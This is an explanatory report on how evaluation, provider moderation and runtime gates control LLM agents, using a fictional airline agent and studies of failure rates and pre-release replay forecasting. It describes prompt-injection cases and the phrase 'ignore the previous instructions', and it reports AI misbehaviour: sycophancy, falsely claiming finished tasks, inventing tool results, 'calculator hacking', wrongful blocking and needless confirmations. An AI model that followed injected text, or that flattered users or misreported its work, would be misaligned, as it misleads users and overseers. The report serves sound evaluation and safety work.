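# Offline evaluation, provider moderation and runtime enforcement in language model applications

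## Where a language model application can be controlled

A language model application is a product that uses a large language model to answer people's questions or act on their behalf, such as the customer-service assistant on an airline's website. Two companies are usually involved. The *provider*, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and serves it to others. The *deployer*, in this case the airline, runs the application. (EU law gives both words different meanings, which the section on law explains.) Anthropic makes much the same distinction when it lists the parties its Claude models work for as Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build on its programming interface, and the end users.

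A deployer has three kinds of control against failures in *production*, meaning use by real users. *Offline evaluation* scores the model or the whole application on chosen inputs, away from real users. *Provider moderation* covers the classifiers, refusals, account sanctions and monitoring that the provider applies under its own policies. *Runtime enforcement* checks a request or an action and can stop it before it takes effect. The component that performs this check is called a *gate*, or a guardrail in industry.

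### One request, from message to reply

The fictional airline in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), built for testing customer-service agents, is a convenient example. An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools over several steps. The airline's agent helps passengers book, change and cancel trips, using a database of 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Six of the agent's thirteen tools write to the database. A written policy limits what the agent may do. Passengers can cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, or later if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, they can still cancel a business ticket, but they can cancel an economy or basic economy ticket only if they have travel insurance that covers their reason.

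Suppose a passenger bought a basic economy ticket three days ago, without insurance, and now wants to cancel because of a change of plans. The right answer is no. The request travels along this path:

| Point on the path | What happens there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The passenger asks for a cancellation and a refund | The passenger writes it; the deployer decides who can write, and how much |
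| System prompt | The application puts standing instructions, here the airline's policy, ahead of the conversation | Deployer |
| Retrieved documents | The application looks up fare conditions, help pages or earlier emails and adds them | The deployer selects them, but outsiders may have written them |
| Model | The model processes all of this text and produces a reply or a tool call | Provider |
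| Tool call | The model's output asks for the cancellation function to run on one reservation | The provider's model produces it; the deployer's code runs it |
| Database change | The booking system cancels the ticket and issues the refund | Deployer |
| Reply | The model writes an answer and the application displays it | The provider's model writes it; the deployer can inspect it first |

The tool call matters most for control. It is only structured text that gives the name of a function and the values to run it with. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The deployer's code reads the call, performs the operation and sends the result back to the model, which may then output another call. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement, with execution "on the application side". The airline therefore has full control over what happens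 between the model's tool call and the database change.

The airline can check a tool call after the model proposes it and before it runs, but it may not do so for every rule. In the environment that Yao and colleagues built, the tools enforce some rules themselves. For example, if the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the function returns an error. For the cancellation rules, the policy text states that the programming interface does not check them and that the agent must. If the model misreads the policy and calls the cancellation function, the function cancels the ticket and starts the refund anyway. A rule in the system prompt influences what the model proposes, but it can't stop the function from running.

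Retrieved documents bring in a different risk, *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads and the model then follows them. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is searching an inbox and comes across an email with an order to forward the last ten messages to an attacker. At the airline, a passenger might upload a letter containing a line, addressed to the assistant, that orders it to treat the ticket as insured. The actions that follow need not look strange. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the danger as a harmful sequence of "individually ordinary tool calls", so a check that examines one call at a time can find nothing wrong with any of them. (Some writers also use the term for a user who simply types "ignore the previous instructions"; OpenAI's *Safety best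 practices* does.)

The division of control in the table has exceptions. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and they have usually finished by the time the deployer's application receives the response. The deployer can therefore leave such a tool switched off but usually can't check each use before it runs. The division also depends on the product. OpenAI sells ready-made customer service agents under the name Presence, with policies, permissions and guardrails included, whereas an airline that runs an open model on rented machines handles nearly all the controls itself. Microsoft offers a workable rule of thumb that security responsibilities generally rest with whoever performs the task.

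The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), makes a customer who builds on a rented platform accountable for user input and the system prompt, while accountability for retrieved documents is shared. If the customer buys a finished application, the application's developer is accountable for the system prompt and the retrieved documents. Only the safety instructions built into the model remain the model provider's responsibility under every arrangement.

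### When each control acts, and on what information

Offline evaluation takes place before the airline releases the agent or a new version of it. It offers the fullest view of the three. A second language model plays the passenger in the test airline, so a wrong cancellation harms no real passenger, and the evaluator can compare the final database with a correct one prepared in advance. If the results are bad, the airline can hold back the release. However, the test cannot control conversations with real passengers after release, and its evidence covers only the situations its designers thought to include.

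Provider moderation acts while a request passes through the provider's systems, and again afterwards. The provider can inspect the text the model produces and the text it receives, including the system prompt, the passenger's message, the tool descriptions and the tool results. It does not receive the code behind the tools and cannot query the airline's database, so a filter that examines a proposed cancellation cannot determine whether the ticket was insured unless that fact appears in the conversation.

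Provider moderation also applies different rules from the deployer's. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is meant to prevent real-world harm, and it extends to the end users of products built on Claude, so it covers the airline's passengers as well as the airline. The policy is not meant to govern whether a basic economy fare is refundable. The provider can enforce the policy by ending a model's response with a refusal, which the deployer's application then has to handle.

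The provider also checks for misuse later. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes monitoring, separate from the filter, that looks for signs that a customer is breaking the terms of service. OpenAI recommends that deployers attach a stable, scrambled identifier for each user to their requests, so that OpenAI and the deployer can trace abuse to one person. If an airline deploys a model without these identifiers, one passenger's misuse is more likely to disrupt access for the whole airline.

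Runtime enforcement acts during the request, on the deployer's side, and can use whatever information the deployer connects to it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), for instance, uses small pieces of code to test the values in a tool call against the current state of the database, information that a provider's filter lacks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a step-by-step check cannot cover actions the agent has not yet generated. An early step that passes the check can therefore still lead to a bad outcome.

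A deployer can put checks at several points in an application. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* lists the user's input, the final output and individual tool calls, and adds human approval for sensitive actions. When an action needs approval, the software records it instead of running it, saves the state of the conversation, and resumes once a person has accepted or rejected the action. Checks are easy to misplace. In OpenAI's toolkit, when several agents hand work to one another, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the one that writes the final answer. OpenAI therefore advises deployers to put checks next to the tool that performs the action.

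VentureBeat's *OpenAI open sourced a new customer service agent framework* describes a demonstration airline agent with two guardrails, one against off-topic requests such as poems and one against attempts to manipulate the model. Our passenger's request would pass both because it is on topic and contains no attack. The refund would then depend on whatever checks ran closer to the cancellation step.

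### Monitoring and enforcement

*Runtime verification* is the engineering term for monitoring a system against a specification while it runs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) traces this usage to work from 2009. The definition doesn't specify what happens when the monitor finds a violation. Dantas and colleagues separate systems that observe and report from systems that observe and intervene, and note that the literature commonly calls both "runtime monitoring". Because of the shared name, a deployer could buy one kind while expecting the other.

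*Mind the GAP* (2026) runs the same rules in two modes. In "observe" mode, the software logs every forbidden tool call and lets it through. In "enforce" mode, it blocks the call and returns a denial message to the model. Both modes would detect the forbidden call in the cancellation example, but observe mode would only give the airline a record of a refund it should not have paid, while enforce mode would leave the ticket unchanged. The code of a check therefore does not determine what kind of control it is. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, for example, runs a monitor over recorded agent behaviour, which makes it a tool for offline evaluation.

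Observing shows what the model attempts without changing its behaviour, and a person reading the log may notice a kind of failure that no rule anticipated. But it can reveal a problem too late to prevent harm. Microsoft (2023) introduced an option that let text reach the user while the content filter was still checking it, and warned that the filter's signal would be delayed, so users might see some harmful passages first. OpenAI offers a similar choice between checks that finish before the agent starts and checks that run in parallel to save time, and recommends the first kind where the cost or risk of starting is too high. A delay matters more for an action that cannot be undone, such as sending an email containing another passenger's address, than for cancelling a booking, which staff can perhaps restore if the seat is still free.

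### Five kinds of failure

An agent can make a *false statement to a customer* without using a tool. An airline's agent, for example, might promise a refund that the fare does not allow. CoSAI cites Air Canada, which had to pay a customer after its chatbot contradicted the airline's bereavement policy. A gate on the database would have had nothing to check, because the false claim was in the reply.

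The mistaken cancellation is an *action against company policy*. The agent may be polite and accurate in everything it writes and still change a record it should have left alone.

A *data leak* discloses information to someone with no right to it, such as when one passenger is shown another's reservation details. CoSAI analyses a case where a prompt injection gets past a chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. It holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting known weaknesses, and the cloud platform for isolating its customers from one another. The application developer is accountable for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the deploying organisation for deciding what data the chatbot could reach. An airline that builds its own agent is both the application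 developer and the deploying organisation.

CoSAI's example of *misuse by a user* is a customer who talked a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. A user might also treat the airline's agent as free access to a powerful model and ask it for something the provider prohibits. The categories overlap, because the dealership's chatbot also made a false statement about what the dealership would accept.

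Finally, the application can *wrongly block a legitimate request*. For example, it might refuse a refund owed to a passenger whose flight the airline cancelled, or a weapons filter might block a traveller who asks how to pack a hunting rifle. Filters and gates can cause this failure themselves, and making them stricter tends to cause more of it. It is easy to miss because wrongly blocked requests can look like prevented harm in the logs.

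### What "guarantee" can mean

People use the word "controlled" for three claims of different strength. The strongest is that a property holds on every run, for example that no forbidden tool call executes, whatever the user types or the model produces. *Agenra* (2026) is built to support such claims. Its core checks each tool call against the state of the task and uses up any quota or approval before the tool runs. The core is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and the developers proved properties of these functions in advance.

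Such a guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. *Agenra* lists what its users must still trust, including the surrounding Python code, the behaviour of external tools and the people who give approvals. The core can check that an approval exists, but it cannot check whether the reviewer judged correctly. For the airline, a gate can look up the booking time, the cabin and the insurance. The insurance may require that the passenger is ill, and the gate has only the passenger's word for that. The guarantee also fails if the database can be reached without going through the gate. It covers only what the application must not do, so a gate that refused every cancellation would still satisfy it.

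A weaker claim is that, under stated assumptions, the probability of failure in a conversation is at most *ε*, with confidence 1 − *δ*. The airline might support this by testing conversations drawn at random from the traffic it expects. The bound then depends on future traffic resembling that sample, on the grader (the program, model or person that scores each test) recognising failures, and on nobody changing the model after the test. Even if a bound of one failure per thousand conversations is correct, a million conversations could contain a thousand failures.

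The weakest assurance is an observed success rate with no guarantee. A filter may stop 95 of 100 attacks in a test, but an attacker who studies the filter will try attacks that the test did not include. Providers mostly claim no more than this for their own safeguards. OpenAI writes that its moderation service "can help reduce the frequency of unsafe content", and Anthropic acknowledges that its layers of defence against prompt injection are, even together, "not a guarantee".

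A gate can support a guarantee for every run if it computes its answer from an explicit rule and recorded data. If it relies on a classifier's score, it will sometimes be wrong even though it runs on every request, so it can support only an observed rate. The airline could therefore have firm assurance that no uninsured basic economy ticket is cancelled three days after booking because of a change of plans, but no comparable assurance about what the agent tells the passenger.

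## What a clean test result says about failures in use

Suppose the airline runs its agent through 1,000 test conversations before release and finds no wrongful cancellations. How much the airline can infer from that result depends on how it built the test.

An offline evaluation has five parts. The *inputs* are the situations the agent must handle. In τ-bench, each one pairs instructions for the simulated passenger, which the agent never sees, with a list of the database changes a correct agent would make. Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until the policy allowed only one outcome. The *application version* is everything that can alter the agent's behaviour, including the model, system prompt, tools and retrieved documents. The *grader* assesses each attempt, and the *score* combines the results, usually as the share of successes. The *release threshold*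 is the score the company requires before putting the version into production. It may need to be much stricter for leaks of passport details than for wrong baggage fees.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that one conversation ends in a failure. If the conversations are independent, the chance that *n* of them all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a high *p*. The usual convention is to look for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

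(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials with no failures, 3/*n* is an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. This approximation, known as the rule of three, is good once *n* exceeds about 30.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at 100,000 conversations |
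|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 0.1, or one every ten days |

The top row gives the number of tasks in the airline part of τ-bench. An agent that passed each task once could still fail in one conversation out of 17.

The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may be zero. A single failure among the 1,000 conversations would raise the bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%. If the developers then fixed the failure and reran the same 1,000 conversations, a clean result would not restore the 0.3% bound, because they would have adjusted the agent to those conversations.

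Measuring a small failure rate takes even more trials than showing that it is below a given limit. About 300,000 trials without a failure would put the rate below one in 100,000. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million trials.

### When the grader misses failures

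So far the calculation has taken the grader's verdicts as correct. Suppose it notices only a share *s* of the real failures. It then records failures at a rate of *s* × *p*, and a clean run bounds that product instead of *p* itself:

*p* ≤ 3/(*s* × *n*)

If the grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. A clean result on 1,000 conversations is then consistent with up to 600 failures a day in an application that handles 100,000 conversations a day.

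A careless grader could well miss half of the failures. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance and company support, and graded each attempt by comparing the final database with the correct one. They then counted how many of 79,853 failed attempts would have passed a weaker check. In 85% of them, the agent had closed the conversation normally. In 67%, it had also called a tool that changes records, and the last tool response showed no error. A grader that passed every attempt with all three signs would have caught only a third of the failures, so 1,000 clean verdicts from it would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 0.9%. In one failed attempt, an employee asked for write access to an internal system, the tool returned an error, and the agent told the employee that it had updated the access.

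Comparing databases also misses some failures. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can process the right return without first asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the policy but still gets a full score.

Where the output is free text, the grader is often another language model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader and had Claude Fable 5.2 re-examine the answers Gemini had marked wrong. Only 3% of them looked correct or defensible. This suggests that the grader raised few false alarms, but the audit did not cover wrong answers marked right, which are the errors that weaken a clean result. To estimate how common those are, someone has to reread a sample of the passed conversations or add known failures to the test and count how many the grader catches.

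### Where the assumptions break

Such a bound holds only while real traffic resembles the test and the system does not change. The rule of three also requires the conversations to be independent of one another.

Real passengers misremember dates, change their minds halfway through and lose patience. Li and colleagues designed their simulated customer to do none of this, so their success rates measure service to a cooperative customer.

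Small differences in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the small open model Phi-4 was about one in a million, compared with 19% for the most effective rewording.

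Failures also tend to cluster on a few inputs. Kim and colleagues found that 82% of the open model gpt-oss-20b's failures on one type of arithmetic problem were on problems containing the fraction 2/7. A test set without that fraction would have made the model look about five times as reliable as it was.

Results are also not independent when they share a task or a cause. An airline could produce 1,000 trials by running 50 tasks 20 times each, but it would still have tested only 50 situations. Li and colleagues account for this in their margins of error by resampling whole tasks, each with all 20 of its attempts. In production, one faulty help page can cause the same wrong answer in thousands of conversations on the same day, even if the average failure rate is low.

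The system itself rarely stays still. A deployer edits the system prompt or adds a tool, and the old result no longer describes the new version. The provider can change the model as well. Gemini 3.5 Flash was one of the models that Kelly and colleagues used to select their questions, but before the main evaluation began, its requests were already going to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that had tested an application on the older model would by then have been running a different one. (A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, a problem that the next section takes up.)

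Adversaries cause the most trouble, because they choose their inputs and can keep trying. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model. When they took only the model's most likely response, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After randomly sampling 10,000 responses to each request, they had at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. A bound on the average failure rate over ordinary traffic offers little protection against someone looking for failures.

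### Consistency and pass^k

An average success rate can also hide how consistently an agent performs when a task is repeated. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of attempts. The first always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, while the second solves each task 60% of the time. Users can rely on the first agent for those 60 tasks but can't rely on the second for any task.

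To separate such cases, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. With *k* = 8, the first agent still scores 60%, and the second scores 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. The better-known pass@k measures the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can run several solutions and keep the one that works, but not an airline, which can't repeat a cancellation and choose the best result.

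To estimate pass^k for a task, an evaluator runs it *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts from the successes, divided by the number of ways to pick *k* from all the attempts:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

With 8 successes in 10 attempts and *k* = 4, this is 70/210, or one third.

In the original 2024 experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight. If it had been equally unreliable on every task, the second figure would have been about 2%, so it must have had some tasks it handled dependably and others it mostly failed. Li and colleagues ran newer models 20 times on each of their 507 tasks:

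| Model | Average success | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | Tasks failed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-5.6-sol has a better average than GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra had nearly three times as many tasks that it solved in every run. It also had more tasks that it failed in every run, but consistent failures may be easier to handle because a company can identify those tasks and send them to its staff. An agent that completes a task four times in five will usually pass a single test run and then fail for one customer in five.

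The same gap appears on easier tasks, but it is smaller. Kelly and colleagues wrote elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam, with four versions of each. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered all four versions correctly four times each. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these are not a random sample of easy questions. People answering the original versions once each got 90.8% right.

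### Forecasting from near misses

Few deployers can afford three million clean trials. The rule of three needs so many because it uses only the verdict on each trial and ignores how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that discarded information to predict failures in a much larger deployment. Their method has four steps:

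1. For each test query, estimate the *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester can sample many responses and count. With access to the model's word probabilities, the tester can instead calculate the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is far cheaper.
2. Convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). The score rises with *p* and spreads out the very small probabilities.
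3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. For a deployment of *n* queries, set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score: ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. Converting back with *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)) gives a forecast for the most failure-prone query among the *n*.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst query reaches 10⁻³. Sampling one response to each query would almost certainly give a clean result. A line through those two points halves the exponent with every tenfold increase in queries, from −6 to −3 to −1.5 to −0.75. The forecast elicitation probability of the worst query is therefore about 3% in a deployment of 10,000 queries and 18% in one of 100,000.

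The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of *S* is almost linear at the high end. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with how model performance scales with training, but they don't prove that it applies.

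In the main experiments, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to draw out harmful instructions. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

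| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response in the whole deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is large, a factor of about 50, although 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and the line produced them in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

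These results mostly concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each query and checked whether each response contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. In those tests, the queries differed in the system prompt, and nobody was trying to provoke a failure.

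The paper's largest extrapolation covers three orders of magnitude. The test and deployment queries also come from the same source, so the forecasts account for more queries but not for new kinds of users or for attackers who adapt.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later found a weakness in that arrangement. They applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They trace the error to three causes. Chance variation in the top ten scores tends to push the forecast up. Curvature in the tail, where the method assumes a straight line, can push it either way. Rare kinds of input that appear in deployment but not in the test always push it down. If one prompt in 300 is of an especially dangerous kind, a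 deployment of 891 prompts will usually contain a few, but a test of 44 will usually contain none, so a line fitted to the test scores cannot account for them.

They propose fine-tuning the model until the forecast fits. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in artificial test settings, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. A deployer that rents its model usually can't retrain it this way.

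Other researchers have found ways to measure elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered model, and then reweight the results to recover the original model's rate. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, but it requires access to the model's weights. For models whose internals only the provider can access, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a step-by-step search for prompts that produce increasingly extreme responses, keeping track of how rare each step is. The method could estimate the probability of runaway, overlong output with as few as 200 queries. Its prompts come from an artificial distribution, though, and the paper warns against reading the results as rates in deployment.

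An airline could apply the basic idea without the full method by running each test conversation 100 times instead of once and looking most closely at the ten that failed most often. Even if the airline didn't trust the extrapolated number, this would show where the agent is likely to fail better than a single clean run would.

### What tests can do that gates cannot

An offline test can compare two versions on identical tasks before either reaches a customer, whereas a runtime gate acts only on the version that is running. The comparison is useful even when the tasks don't perfectly match production. In experiments by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had the best average, just ahead of GPT-5.4, but on the 104 travel and hospitality tasks it succeeded only 50% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-5.4. A hotel or airline that chose by the overall ranking would have picked the agent that did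 worse on tasks in its own industry.

Tests can also find failures that nobody has written a rule for. Li and colleagues compared the whole final database with the correct one, so they caught unintended changes in 43% of the failed attempts without listing them in advance. In 25%, an expected change was missing. A gate on tool calls cannot catch a missing action or a false statement in a reply, because neither is a tool call. In one conversation, a customer asked about a parcel marked as delivered that had never arrived. The agent read out the status of the complaint and the customer thanked it, but the agent did not put the complaint on hold pending an investigation, which company policy required.

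Red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system, is another good way to find unknown failures. Eshra and colleagues point out that it does not give a failure rate, because the testers choose inputs that are likely to cause failures.

Gates need testing too, because a live gate's log lists what it blocked, but the violations it let through look like ordinary traffic. A test with known answers can measure the *miss rate*, the share of real violations that the gate lets through, and the *false-block rate*, the share of acceptable requests or actions that it stops. Running the agent with the gate on and off also shows whether the gate interferes with legitimate work, as in the airline experiment in the section on rule checks. By the rule of three, a gate that blocks all 300 forbidden actions in a test could still have a miss rate as high as 1%. That bound holds only if the 300 actions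 are varied, since repeating one attack adds little information.

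## Predicting failures by replaying real conversations

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Three days after completing the rollout, it began withdrawing the update because the new version flattered users. The new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

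OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before it released a new version of its model. The offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI released the new version because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

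The live trial had its own weakness, because OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users both to help train the update and as one measure in the trial. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to please raters was likely to do well.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good. But a sycophancy test will not catch other behaviour problems that nobody has thought to test for. One way to look for them is to give the new model messages that people really send.

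### How the replay works

Williams and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, call their version of this idea deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the *prefix*) and discard the rest.
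2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each kind, and count. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

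Freezing the graders matters because changing their instructions could raise or lower the measured rate even if the model behaved as forecast. The method replays only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model's answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Graders running on GPT-5 Thinking checked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sycophancy was not a category, although two categories, encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusional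 beliefs, come close to it.

The data excluded enterprise customers and all traffic through OpenAI's API, which most deployers use to reach the models. The rates therefore apply to ChatGPT and could be quite different for an airline's assistant.

### How close the forecasts came

The simplest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, across nine categories of disallowed content. Over three releases, a category's failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

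Extremism accounts for part of that gap. No model failed on the challenging prompts for extremism, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction. This explains three of the six misses for challenging prompts. Without extremism, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 9 of 10 cases, and challenging prompts did so in 7 of 10. Replay still does better, but on very few cases. Its one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which replay predicted would become less common but which rose by two thirds.

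Replay can also forecast the rate itself. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts had a median error of 1.5 times, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better or worse than that:

| Failure, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
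|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results successfully anticipated a threefold rise that nobody could have predicted from the previous release. For emotional dependence, the category in the table closest to the GPT-4o problem, the forecast showed a slight fall, but the rate rose 2.5 times.

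The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The true rate was 21 times the forecast. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 3.

Assuming no change turned out to be hard to beat in general. Replay was closer for only 11 of the 20 categories. For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real count:

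score = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the forecast rate, *N* is the number of replies checked and *K* is the number flagged. A lower score is better. Averaged over all 20 categories, replay did no better than the previous release's rates (*p*-value 0.66). Without the invented facts category, replay would have done slightly better than those rates.

Replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. This suggests that replay is most useful when rates change substantially, which is also when a developer most needs a warning. But the developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much, and an inaccurate replay can show a change where there is none.

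Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before the model's release, and those did not clearly beat challenging prompts (*p*-value 0.13). They then improved the pipeline and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. These later forecasts, shown in the table, beat the challenging prompts with a *p*-value of 0.047 after the team corrected errors in the comparison figures. Because they made those corrections after seeing the results, they do not count this as confirmation.

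### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can go wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the replay does not reproduce production conditions. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own release. The messages then match real use, so any difference from the production rate must come from the replay's conditions or from chance. Comparing the replays of GPT-5.4 on old and new prefixes shows the effect of the messages.

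The replay's conditions caused most of the largest errors. Under perfect conditions, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, which it has since fixed. If that is right, later forecasts should be better. But in late April 2026, about seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 release, OpenAI still warned of "sometimes significant biases" when it published replay estimates in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next model. It suspected that an apparent increase in invented facts came partly from the software that removes personal details from conversations.

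In real traffic, the failure rate for the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this weekly variation, but it is still a reason to replay recent conversations instead of old ones.

The audit for unlisted failures has had only one real test, which was retrospective and involved a fairly common behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. They conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming the audit detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times.

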